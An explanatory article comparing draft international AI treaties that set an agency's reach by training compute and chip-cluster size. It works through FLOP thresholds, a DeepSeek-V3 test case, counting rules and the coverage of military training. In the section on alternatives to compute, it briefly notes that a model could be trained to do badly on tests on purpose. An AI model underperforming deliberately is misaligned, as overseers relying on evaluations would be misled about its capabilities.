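# Draft AI treaties that set an international body's reach by computing power, and how they treat military training runs

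## The draft treaties and the idea of setting an agency's reach by computing power

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers and campaign groups published five proposals for an international agreement that would limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) according to how much computation it uses. The simplest version bans only training that takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Others require a licence above that limit instead, or keep the ban and supervise training in a range below it. Most of the drafters fear that developers could lose control of artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, and that human extinction could follow. No government has formally proposed any of the five.

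Armed forces and intelligence agencies can also train AI models, and they have reasons to do it in secret. Existing AI law mostly does not cover them. But a limit on the number of computing operations used in training could bring military training under an international body, if states would accept one, because the count is the same whether the computers belong to a navy or a chatbot company.

### What training compute measures

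A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's output. Each adjustment takes arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a training run is its training compute. After the first large run, developers usually do smaller rounds of further training (post-training), then run the finished model to get answers or actions from it (inference).

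FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which is a property of hardware. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Slow hardware can still reach a large total given enough time, so a drafter who wants to prevent large training runs has a reason to limit speed as well. Some of the drafts also limit hardware.

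Large training runs need many chips to finish in a practical amount of time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure hardware against NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip that performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. One H100 at full speed would need about 640 years to do this. Ten thousand would need 23 days, or about seven weeks at half speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs. The chips also need a great deal of electricity, and fast connections to exchange results throughout the run.

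Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for specialised chips. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, according to a May 2026 *Summary* of the same draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit where Scher and colleagues work. NVIDIA designs most specialised chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. With so few companies involved, an inspectorate could hope to track the chips. It would have no comparable way to track software, which anyone can copy.

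### Why drafters chose compute

The main attraction of a compute limit is that a regulator can check a planned training run against it before the run starts. A rule meant to prevent a dangerous model has to apply before the model exists, and developers know roughly how much compute a run will take in advance. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

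Capability, by contrast, can be reliably established only by testing a model after training, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. More compute lowers a model's error rate fairly smoothly, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws", but practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on simple sums, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that counts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. That may not matter much to a regulator if the danger comes from getting the answer exactly right.

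Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them regulate by training compute. Drafters have considered other measures. The number of parameters tends to rise with compute but is harder to monitor. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and a model's design is hard to quantify. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its threshold but concedes that these are hard to predict. Tests of finished models can be unreliable because small changes in the wording of a question can change the score, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose.

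An agency can also check compute use after a training run. Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour, so many of the records already exist. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Lower thresholds exempt fewer of them, and Scholefield and colleagues note that the treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than European and American lawmakers have.

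All this is a good case for using compute as a first filter, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends. Models above the threshold are studied more closely, and what happens next depends on the results. The case for a ban is weaker. Testing a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and money, but a ban would prevent the model from being built, so nobody would find out that it was harmless.

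The drafters who want a ban acknowledge that compute thresholds are imperfect. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, calls them "imperfect proxies" in the treaty text and has the parties (the states that have joined) review them every year. Scher and colleagues argue that the threshold should be cautious because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. They add that setting it too high is a hard mistake to undo, because once a catastrophic model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. A reader who thinks the chance is far lower will see permanent limits on harmless training as a heavy burden.

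### Coverage by purpose and coverage by size

A rule has purpose-based scope if it covers an AI system because of what the system is for. It has purpose-blind scope if coverage depends only on the size of the training run or chip cluster, regardless of who runs it or why. The law now in force in Europe has purpose-based scope, at least for military and intelligence uses.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems from the Act where their sale or use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. The same paragraph leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged, and it also excludes systems from outside the European market if their output is used in the Union only for those purposes. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a system that an army shares with a civilian authority does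 not qualify.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* bases the military part of the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and on the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. A legal analyst writing on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, expects problems in practice because national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the exclusion does not mention. The EU (2026) left paragraph 3 unchanged when it amended the Act in July with its "Digital Omnibus on AI".

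The Act also sets a training-compute threshold above which general-purpose models are subject to extra duties. A law can therefore use a compute threshold and still exempt military uses. The Act is mainly a product law. Paragraph 8 of the same article exempts research, testing and development that happens before a system or model reaches the market, whereas the treaty drafts apply to the training run itself.

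The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes it as the first binding international AI treaty and counts the exemption for national security among the key compromises of the negotiation. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention. It also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, provided the party still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Under these exemptions, an outside body would have nothing to inspect in a defence ministry.

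In a treaty about dangerous technology, the weakness of purpose-based scope is that the state usually decides a project's purpose and can keep inspectors out by calling it military. Purpose-blind scope removes that option, but foreign inspectors must then get close enough to secret work to measure it, and many governments would refuse for that reason alone. In 2023, Robert Trager and others took the politically easier course and proposed international rules for civilian AI only. A draft can also set a limit by size without mentioning armed forces, which leaves it unclear whether a defence ministry's training runs count.

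### The five texts

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation came first, in 2023. Its central institution is a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would research AI safety and could train models above the limit that binds everyone else. Miotti drew on that proposal for the compute-cap treaty later the same year. Miotti is the only author named on the paper, though Scholefield and colleagues credit Akash Wasil as co-author. The paper contains a complete treaty in fourteen articles, but the treaty creates no agency. Article VI only obliges the parties to negotiate one in good faith, which would enforce and adjust the limits. Until that agency exists, each state enforces the cap at home and reports its own large stocks of chips.

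Miotti and Bilge then joined Dave Kasten and James Newport to write *A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase policy plan from the campaign group ControlAI. National laws would first hold off superintelligence for 20 years, international institutions would then keep the arrangement stable, and research into controllable AI would follow. One of the institutions, GUARD, is a shared research body. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's 2025 licensing brief, has a narrower geographic scope. It would turn the existing AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, into national regulators. They would issue one licence for large training runs, another for large data centres and cloud providers, and a third for applications built on a licensed model. Some capabilities, such as AI that improves other AI, would be illegal at any level of compute.

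The Conditional AI Safety Treaty began as an essay in *Time*. A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the forum post about the essay, asked for draft treaty language and was told that none was public yet. A March 2025 paper by Scholefield and colleagues fills in much of the detail, but as recommendations rather than treaty articles. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and of their developers' security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, they could order a pause in training.

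The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and leaves further technical detail to annexes. Scher and colleagues call its numbers guesses that need more study.

| Text | Authors and date | Legal form | Body created | Licence or ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Tolga Bilge, 2023 | Treaty proposal | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Ban above the limit except in the laboratory; total ban above a higher limit |
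| Compute-cap treaty | Miotti, 2023 | Full treaty text | None yet; duty to negotiate an agency | Ban above the upper limit, regulation in the band below |
| *A Narrow Path* and its licensing brief | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, 2024; ControlAI, 2025 | Policy plan; policy brief | GUARD and other international institutions; national regulators in the brief | Licences, with a ban on listed capabilities |
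| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Research paper with recommendations | Network of AI safety institutes | Permission under oversight, with power to pause |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Full treaty text | Executive Council and Coalition Technical Body | Ban above the upper limit, approval and monitoring in the band below |

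The drafts all use compute partly because they come from a small circle of people, so their agreement carries less weight than it would if they had been written independently. Miotti or Bilge helped write each of the first three, and Scholefield and colleagues thank Bilge for comments on the fourth.

MIRI's text is a second version. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt. The two versions share most of their technical definitions but set up different institutions. The first creates an International Superintelligence Agency, modeled on the body that polices the chemical weapons ban. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, sets policy and the budget. An executive council of 15 has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council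 and ten for elected states. The council decides most questions by majority, so it could send inspectors to a suspicious site over the objection of the United States or China.

The November version drops the conference and replaces the agency with a "coalition". Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, who must agree on every active decision. Each can also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the expert staff. The Director-General can still change a compute limit alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement adapts faster when few states have to consent to a change. They are probably right about speed when the two governments agree. But the arrangement also gives vetoes to the two states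 with the most advanced AI programmes, whose own runs the body would most need to check.

None of these drafts is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not exist, and in May 2026 MIRI set out a staged route that starts with joint promises not to use AI against critical infrastructure. Beyond the five, no official or civil-society draft from 2026 is known to use a compute trigger. The most similar proposal is *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, an undated plan for an international organisation that would gather most of the world's advanced AI hardware into a few secure facilities. Its limits depend on what a model can do, so it would have to solve the problem of measuring capabilities, which the five drafts avoid by using compute.

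## Training thresholds: which runs each draft covers

Miotti's treaty and MIRI's draft both set an upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Miotti's treaty would require every party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above that limit, and Article II makes no exception for existing systems. GPT-4 had been on the market for months when the treaty appeared, so the parties would have had to withdraw it. MIRI's draft stops only new training. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, people could keep using any model that predates the agreement, even one above the limit.

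The thresholds in these drafts mean little without knowing what happens to a run that exceeds them. It also matters how the operations are counted and who counts them, but most of the drafts are vague about both.

### The limits and what happens above them

Miotti calls 10²⁴ FLOP the Moratorium Threshold and adds a lower Danger Threshold at 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two has to show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards", which each state writes for itself. The treaty's examples of these include information security rules, outside audits, forecasts of dangerous capabilities and numerical estimates of risk.

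A threshold of 10²¹ FLOP is very low. One H100 could reach it in about twelve days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their training-time estimates. As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and 130 billion word fragments would therefore be almost exactly at the threshold, and a university group could afford to train one. The treaty also bans human-level AI at any level of compute, so even a run below 10²¹ FLOP would be illegal if it produced such a system.

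Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, recommended the same 10²⁴ cap to governments ahead of that year's AI safety summit in Britain, and described it as roughly the size of ChatGPT. They would ban larger runs except at MAGIC, a proposed international laboratory. They also propose a lower threshold, without giving a number, above which the duty on developers is much heavier than in the treaty. A developer would have to produce positive evidence that its system is safe before building it, just as the builder of a nuclear reactor has to show that the added cancer risk stays below a fixed level. But Miotti and Wasil concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If regulators took the test seriously, nobody could pass it at present, and the ban would in effect begin at the lower threshold.

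Miotti and Wasil support their cap of 10²⁴ with old extrapolations of when computers would match the brain, GPT-4's scores on law and university entrance exams, and forecasts of human-level AI within a few years. These may be good reasons to stop soon, but they don't favour 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵. The observation that most AI development needs far less than 10²⁴ is more relevant, because it bears on how much development the cap would restrict. Miotti and Wasil also get their main warning backwards. They write twice that if the threshold is set "too low", human-level AI could arrive outside the laboratory or before the world is ready, but that would follow from setting it too high.

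Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation starts restricting training runs at a lower threshold. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only the Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train above 10²³ FLOP, and no one could train above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That ceiling is a quarter more compute than GPT-4's training used, so the laboratory could train models at GPT-4's scale but not much beyond it.

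ControlAI's licensing brief is far more permissive about the size of training runs. A developer training above 10²⁵ FLOP would need a licence from the national regulator and a plan for reducing the risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. The British edition uses the same threshold. Compute may not be the only test, because the regulator's remit covers models above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks", but the brief names no benchmark. It also sets no penalty for training without a licence. The penalties in the international edition, which range from loss of licence to deletion of the system and criminal charges, are for breaching its separate list of prohibited capabilities.

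That list, which applies at any level of compute, may be the more demanding part of the scheme. Its ban on AI that improves other AI is also in *A Narrow Path*, whose executive summary has no FLOP figures. When ControlAI's team posted the summary on a forum, they explained that the rule applies only to systems "found via mathematical optimization" and exempts software written by people. A reader replied that this would still seem to cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. The reader has a point, since developers train all of these systems by optimisation.

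Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets the AI safety institutes choose the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it, instead of specifying a number. The institutes may also use other measures alongside compute. They would repeatedly test any model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. The advantage is that the people who know most about the models would pick the figure, and they could pick it late. However, a government would have to sign without knowing which of its training runs would be subject to outside audit. The recommendations also leave open what happens if the American and Chinese institutes want different numbers.

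MIRI's draft has three limits:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a party must report a run to the Coalition Technical Body before it starts and wait for approval.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is illegal.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, every training run is illegal unless the Technical Body has granted a carve-out.

The report must include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must also approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the Technical Body can demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP partly because it would take about a week on 16 H100s, which is more than a hobbyist would use by accident, and partly because models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

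Under Article II of the draft, any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The other parties therefore wouldn't have to prove what a government meant to do with a large run, which would be hard if the run was secret. A party that discovers an illegal run on its own territory must report it and stop it. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a word like "dangerous", and Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for using one, the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

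Scher and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below the size of existing fleets and made the signatories scrap dozens of large warships. Miotti's treaty is closer to it in this respect, since it would have governments scrap models. Scher and colleagues don't think scrapping models is feasible, because developers have released the parameters of many large models for anyone to download, and no inspector could collect all the copies. They think governments can still prevent large modifications to those models, which is the purpose of the 10²³ limit on post-training.

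Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, technical notes to a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, outline a proposal, not a treaty, for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. It would start with American measures, including a register of all runs above 10²⁵, and move on to an international agreement. The cap is a thousand times higher than Miotti's or MIRI's. Lawmakers' thresholds lie in between. Scholefield and colleagues list the EU AI Act at 10²⁵ and President Biden's 2023 executive order at 10²⁶. The order, which is no longer in force, required developers to report to the government above that threshold.

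### One run under every draft: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient test because its maker published the figures that the calculation needs. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, its active parameters, for each word fragment (or token) it processes. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

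6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations the computer does per active parameter for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) produce the model's output, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameters. Scher and colleagues give the total as 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all 671 billion parameters instead of only the active ones would give about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much. That error alone would put the model over ControlAI's licence threshold and into the range where Bilge's treaty bans training altogether.

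| Text | Limits in FLOP | A new run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | 10²³: joint laboratory only; 2.5 × 10²⁵: total ban | Legal only in the joint laboratory |
| Miotti's treaty | 10²¹: regulation; 10²⁴: ban | Illegal |
| *Taking control* | Lower threshold without a number: proof of safety; 10²⁴: ban outside MAGIC | Legal only in MAGIC |
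| ControlAI's licensing brief | 10²⁵: training licence | No training licence needed |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes to decide | Depends on the number they choose |
| MIRI's draft | 10²²: report and approval; 10²³: ban on post-training; 10²⁴: ban on all runs | Illegal without a carve-out |
| *Keep the Future Human* (proposal, not a treaty) | 10²⁵: registration; 10²⁷: ban | No registration needed |

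The table is about a new training run, but DeepSeek-V3 already exists and anyone can download it. MIRI's draft would let people keep it, use it, and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, while Miotti's treaty would make it illegal to have a copy.

DeepSeek later trained the base version of V3 further to make DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Scher and colleagues, using data from the research group Epoch AI, put R1's total at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Subtracting V3's share leaves about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the later training. Both totals are rough and the difference is even less certain, but it is probably several times MIRI's post-training limit. If the agreement had entered into force in the weeks between the two releases, it would have left V3 legal but prohibited R1.

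### How to count the operations

These thresholds depend on a shared definition of one operation, which may not exist. A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are less exact but faster to work with. An operation on 8-bit numbers is therefore less work than one on 32-bit numbers, and a limit in FLOP needs a rule for whether the two count equally.

Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting others. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. If an inspector counts every operation as one, regardless of length, the run comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ and is illegal. If the inspector converts by length, four 8-bit operations make one 32-bit operation, and a run done wholly in 8 bits comes to 8.2 × 10²³, which is under the limit. If a little more than a fifth of the operations used 16 bits, the total would be over the limit again. On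 a very literal reading, only 32-bit operations count, and most modern training would count for almost nothing. Miotti presumably did not intend that, but a government that wanted to keep its model could argue for it, and the treaty leaves such disputes to negotiation between the parties.

Under MIRI's draft, a developer can't avoid the 10²⁴ limit by using numbers below 16 bits. An inspector takes the higher of two figures, the plain count of operations in whatever format the developer used and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations with 8-bit numbers might convert to only 5 × 10²³ 16-bit operations, but the plain count puts it at the limit. A run of 6 × 10²³ operations with 32-bit numbers has a plain count under the limit, but it is illegal because its 16-bit equivalent is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The articles on definitions and training include no conversion table,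 so these examples multiply by the number of bits, as the draft's formula for measuring chips does. ControlAI's brief has no rule on precision, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the matter to the institutes.

Fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually takes much less computing power than the original run, but it can change what a model is able to do. MIRI's draft counts it as a training run, along with any other process that optimises a model's parameters. But the draft and its commentary differ on how far the special post-training limit reaches. The definition in Article II covers all post-training above 10²³ FLOP and mentions older models only as an example. According to the commentary, the limit is meant to control changes to models that existed before the agreement. A new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP of initial training and 2 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training would have a total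 below 10²⁴, so on the commentary's reading it could go ahead with approval, but the wording of Article II would make the post-training illegal. Developers now do much of their work in post-training, so the drafters would need to settle this.

ControlAI's brief judges modified models by their gain in capability, without a numerical threshold. The regulator grants the application licence automatically if the changes to a licensed model bring no significant gain. This is sensible in principle, because the gain is the main concern. But somebody has to measure it, and the brief doesn't define "significant".

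Developers can also split training into several runs. MIRI's draft is weak here because Articles II and IV limit each training run but have no rule for adding successive runs together. This matters less for runs above 10²², which all need approval, so an inspector could notice a series. Runs below 10²² have no oversight. Eleven rounds of post-training, each just under that line, would together exceed the 10²³ limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, they would take about eleven weeks on 16 H100s, the largest set of chips the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring. An inspector could argue that the eleven linked rounds are one "computational process", the phrase in the draft's definition, and might well win, but an explicit rule would be better.

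Miotti's treaty mostly applies its thresholds to systems instead of runs. They depend on the compute "required to develop" a system, which seems to include every stage of training, even stages carried out by different developers. Yet the article on emergency plans refers to stopping a training run as it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, which suggests that the threshold applies to a single run. The treaty has no rule on fine-tuning or on adding up compute across runs. The word "required" could also cause trouble, because the compute required to develop a system falls as methods improve, even though the amount its developer used stays the same.

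Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about which compute should count toward a threshold. Some would count only the first large training run, while others would add post-training and the compute a model uses to answer questions. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty again leaves the choice to the institutes.

Keep the Future Human has the most complete rule. It counts every computation that could have changed the model's output if the computation's result had been different, including training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, a method known as distillation, the large model's training counts as well. A small model that took 10²¹ FLOP to distil from DeepSeek-V3 would have a total of at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's definition of a training run covers processes that optimise parameters, so it excludes the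 computation a large model uses to write examples for a smaller one.

The inclusive rule is hard to apply strictly. It counts compute back through earlier models until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input, and it requires regulators to assume a connection when in doubt. Because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems, the total for a model trained on web pages could include the compute behind every chatbot whose writing was in its training data, which nobody could calculate. A regulator would have to settle for approximations, and Keep the Future Human provides some. For a single model trained on material that people wrote, the total is the training compute that developers usually report. Trial versions that a person looked at and discarded don't count. MIRI's draft, by contrast, treats a large automated search for the best training settings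 as a training run in itself, as long as the search updates the model's parameters.

The thresholds in the table are therefore not directly comparable. A cap of 10²⁷ that also counts the compute used to train a model's ancestors is still much looser than a cap of 10²⁴ on a single run, but for a heavily distilled model it is less than a thousand times looser.

The drafts also differ on who counts the compute. Under MIRI's draft, the party that wants to train a model supplies the first estimate. The Technical Body can check it, because the code and the data reveal the two quantities that the rule of thumb requires. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have cloud companies report how much compute their customers use, "to the best of their ability". A developer with its own data centre doesn't use a cloud company, so the institutes would need another source for its total. Keep the Future Human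 avoids this gap by putting the duty on whoever has custody of the hardware. ControlAI's brief has developers apply for a licence but doesn't explain how the regulator would verify the figure in the application. Under Miotti's treaty, a government that trained a model would check its own count, because no agency is in place yet.

### How much of the field each limit would catch

According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The range is wide partly because many developers don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The count is cumulative, so it can only have risen since. Miotti's treaty would make it illegal to own or use any of these models, while MIRI's draft would allow their continued use and restrict only further training.

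Three models that were close to the state of the art when released took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for download in 2025 and which took about 5 × 10²⁴. A treaty with MIRI's or Miotti's limit of 10²⁴ would have stopped all three, but they would not have needed a licence under ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵. GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵, would have needed one. The cap in Keep the Future Human is fifty times higher than GPT-4's training compute.

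It is not entirely clear how far MIRI's limit lies below the best current models. Scher and colleagues write that many models near the frontier are only slightly above it, while MIRI elsewhere describes its thresholds as far lower than today's frontier models. Both statements can be true if the most capable models took much more compute than the ones just below them, which is probably the explanation. MIRI does not believe today's frontier models are dangerous yet in the sense that concerns it, so the limit would forbid new models of a kind that its drafters think are safe. They accept this to leave a safety margin, because better methods will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP yield a more capable model in future. The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026 keeps both the 10²² and the 10²⁴ limits.

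## Chip limits: which hardware each draft covers

A training threshold applies only once somebody plans a run, and a government that wants to train a model in secret can leave the run unreported. MIRI's draft and ControlAI's licensing brief therefore also set a limit on hardware. Any site with enough computing capacity comes under supervision, even if nobody has ever trained a model there.

The hardware limit supports the training limit by keeping every unsupervised site slow. Scher and colleagues want to make an illegal run at such a site "infeasibly slow", so that inspectors need to watch only the faster sites.

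The usual case for tracking hardware instead of software is strongest for the biggest sites. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) bases this case on the physical size of clusters and data centres. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. But MIRI's limit starts at 17 H100s, which would fit into three servers and could be kept in a basement.

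### MIRI's covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are "physically co-located".
- The connections between their separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

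One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To convert other chips, an inspector calculates a score called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's score is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it is working on. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, leaving out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step is two operations. An H100 does 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the score stays the same. The number format can therefore decide whether a training run is legal, but it doesn't change the score of a cluster of H100s, which is the sum of its chips' scores. The limit for a cluster is 253,440.

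The draft's examples of covered clusters include three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, a single GB200 NVL72 (a rack-sized NVIDIA server) and "every supercomputer". The definition excludes two eight-chip H100 servers, which have exactly 16 chips.

The definition doesn't require the chips to have the same owner or to be connected to each other. If three companies each rented space for one server in the same building, the three servers together would count as a covered cluster. A gaming venue might also be covered, because about fifty of the fastest gaming PCs, each with roughly a third of the computing power of an H100, would exceed the limit.

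The bandwidth condition is even broader if taken literally. It adds up the connections between all the machines, so 300 home computers with connections of 100 megabits per second would exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, and they could easily have the capacity of 30 H100s. Scher and colleagues can't have meant to cover such a group of computers. They explain in their commentary that they chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centres are slower, which suggests they meant the link between one machine and another. The final text would have to make this clear.

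### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues wanted a chip limit low enough to prevent dangerous training and high enough for governments to enforce. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, could pass the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the general ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they think small training runs pose little risk as long as their separate ban on research into better training methods holds.

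Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit of 16 would affect very few individuals. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI keeps that limit and compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Some university labs would already be over the limit, and others would exceed it with their next purchase.

The main argument against a lower limit is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They acknowledge that a limit of 16 chips is well inside the difficult range.

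The paper adds that the limit may nevertheless have to come down, for example from 16 chips to 8, and leaves that decision to the Technical Body. Halving the limit would double the training times, to about 15 days for 10²² FLOP and four years for 10²⁴. Anyone could still keep one eight-chip H100 server. Any lower limit would require governments to keep track of individual servers.

Better training methods could force the chip limit down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year, and they say the largest cluster a treaty can safely ignore shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years. They rely on the research ban to prevent this, so the limit can stay at 16 only as long as the ban works.

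A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents, so eight of them use up the whole allowance. Keep the Future Human concedes that any fixed limit on computing speed will cover smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves, and eventually single chips. This extends the limit to owners whom the drafters originally meant to leave alone, but doesn't weaken it.

### ControlAI's compute licence

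ControlAI's brief would require cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to get a compute licence, track their hardware and follow "know-your-customer" rules. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal, under which American cloud companies would report who their customers are and what those customers intend to do, and flag any that fit a high-risk profile.

The brief doesn't say which number format it uses. On 16-bit numbers, an H100 does 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is equal to about 101 H100s:

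10¹⁷ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101

An H100 chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so about 51 are enough to require a licence if the limit is measured in 8-bit operations. A data centre with 75 H100s would need a licence on that measure, but not if the limit is measured in 16-bit operations. A formula like MIRI's would remove the ambiguity.

The word "operating" is also unclear. A site with 150 H100s running at half speed does about 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is under the limit, but its capacity is well over it. The brief doesn't say whether a cloud company with many small sites should count them together. ControlAI probably means total capacity in both cases, since a limit on use would be very hard to check.

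The table shows how long hardware at each limit would take to reach the training thresholds. The times for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s assume that the licence and the training run use the same number format. If a regulator rates the site in 16-bit operations and the owner trains with 8-bit numbers, those times halve.

| Hardware | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, 8-bit numbers, half speed | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years |
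| 16 H100s, 8-bit numbers, half speed | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, half speed | 2 days | 23 days | 231 days | 6 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, full speed | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3 years |

ControlAI's hardware limit suits its own training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP reasonably well, because a site without a compute licence would need more than three years to reach that much. The limit would poorly suit a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because the same site could reach that in under four months.

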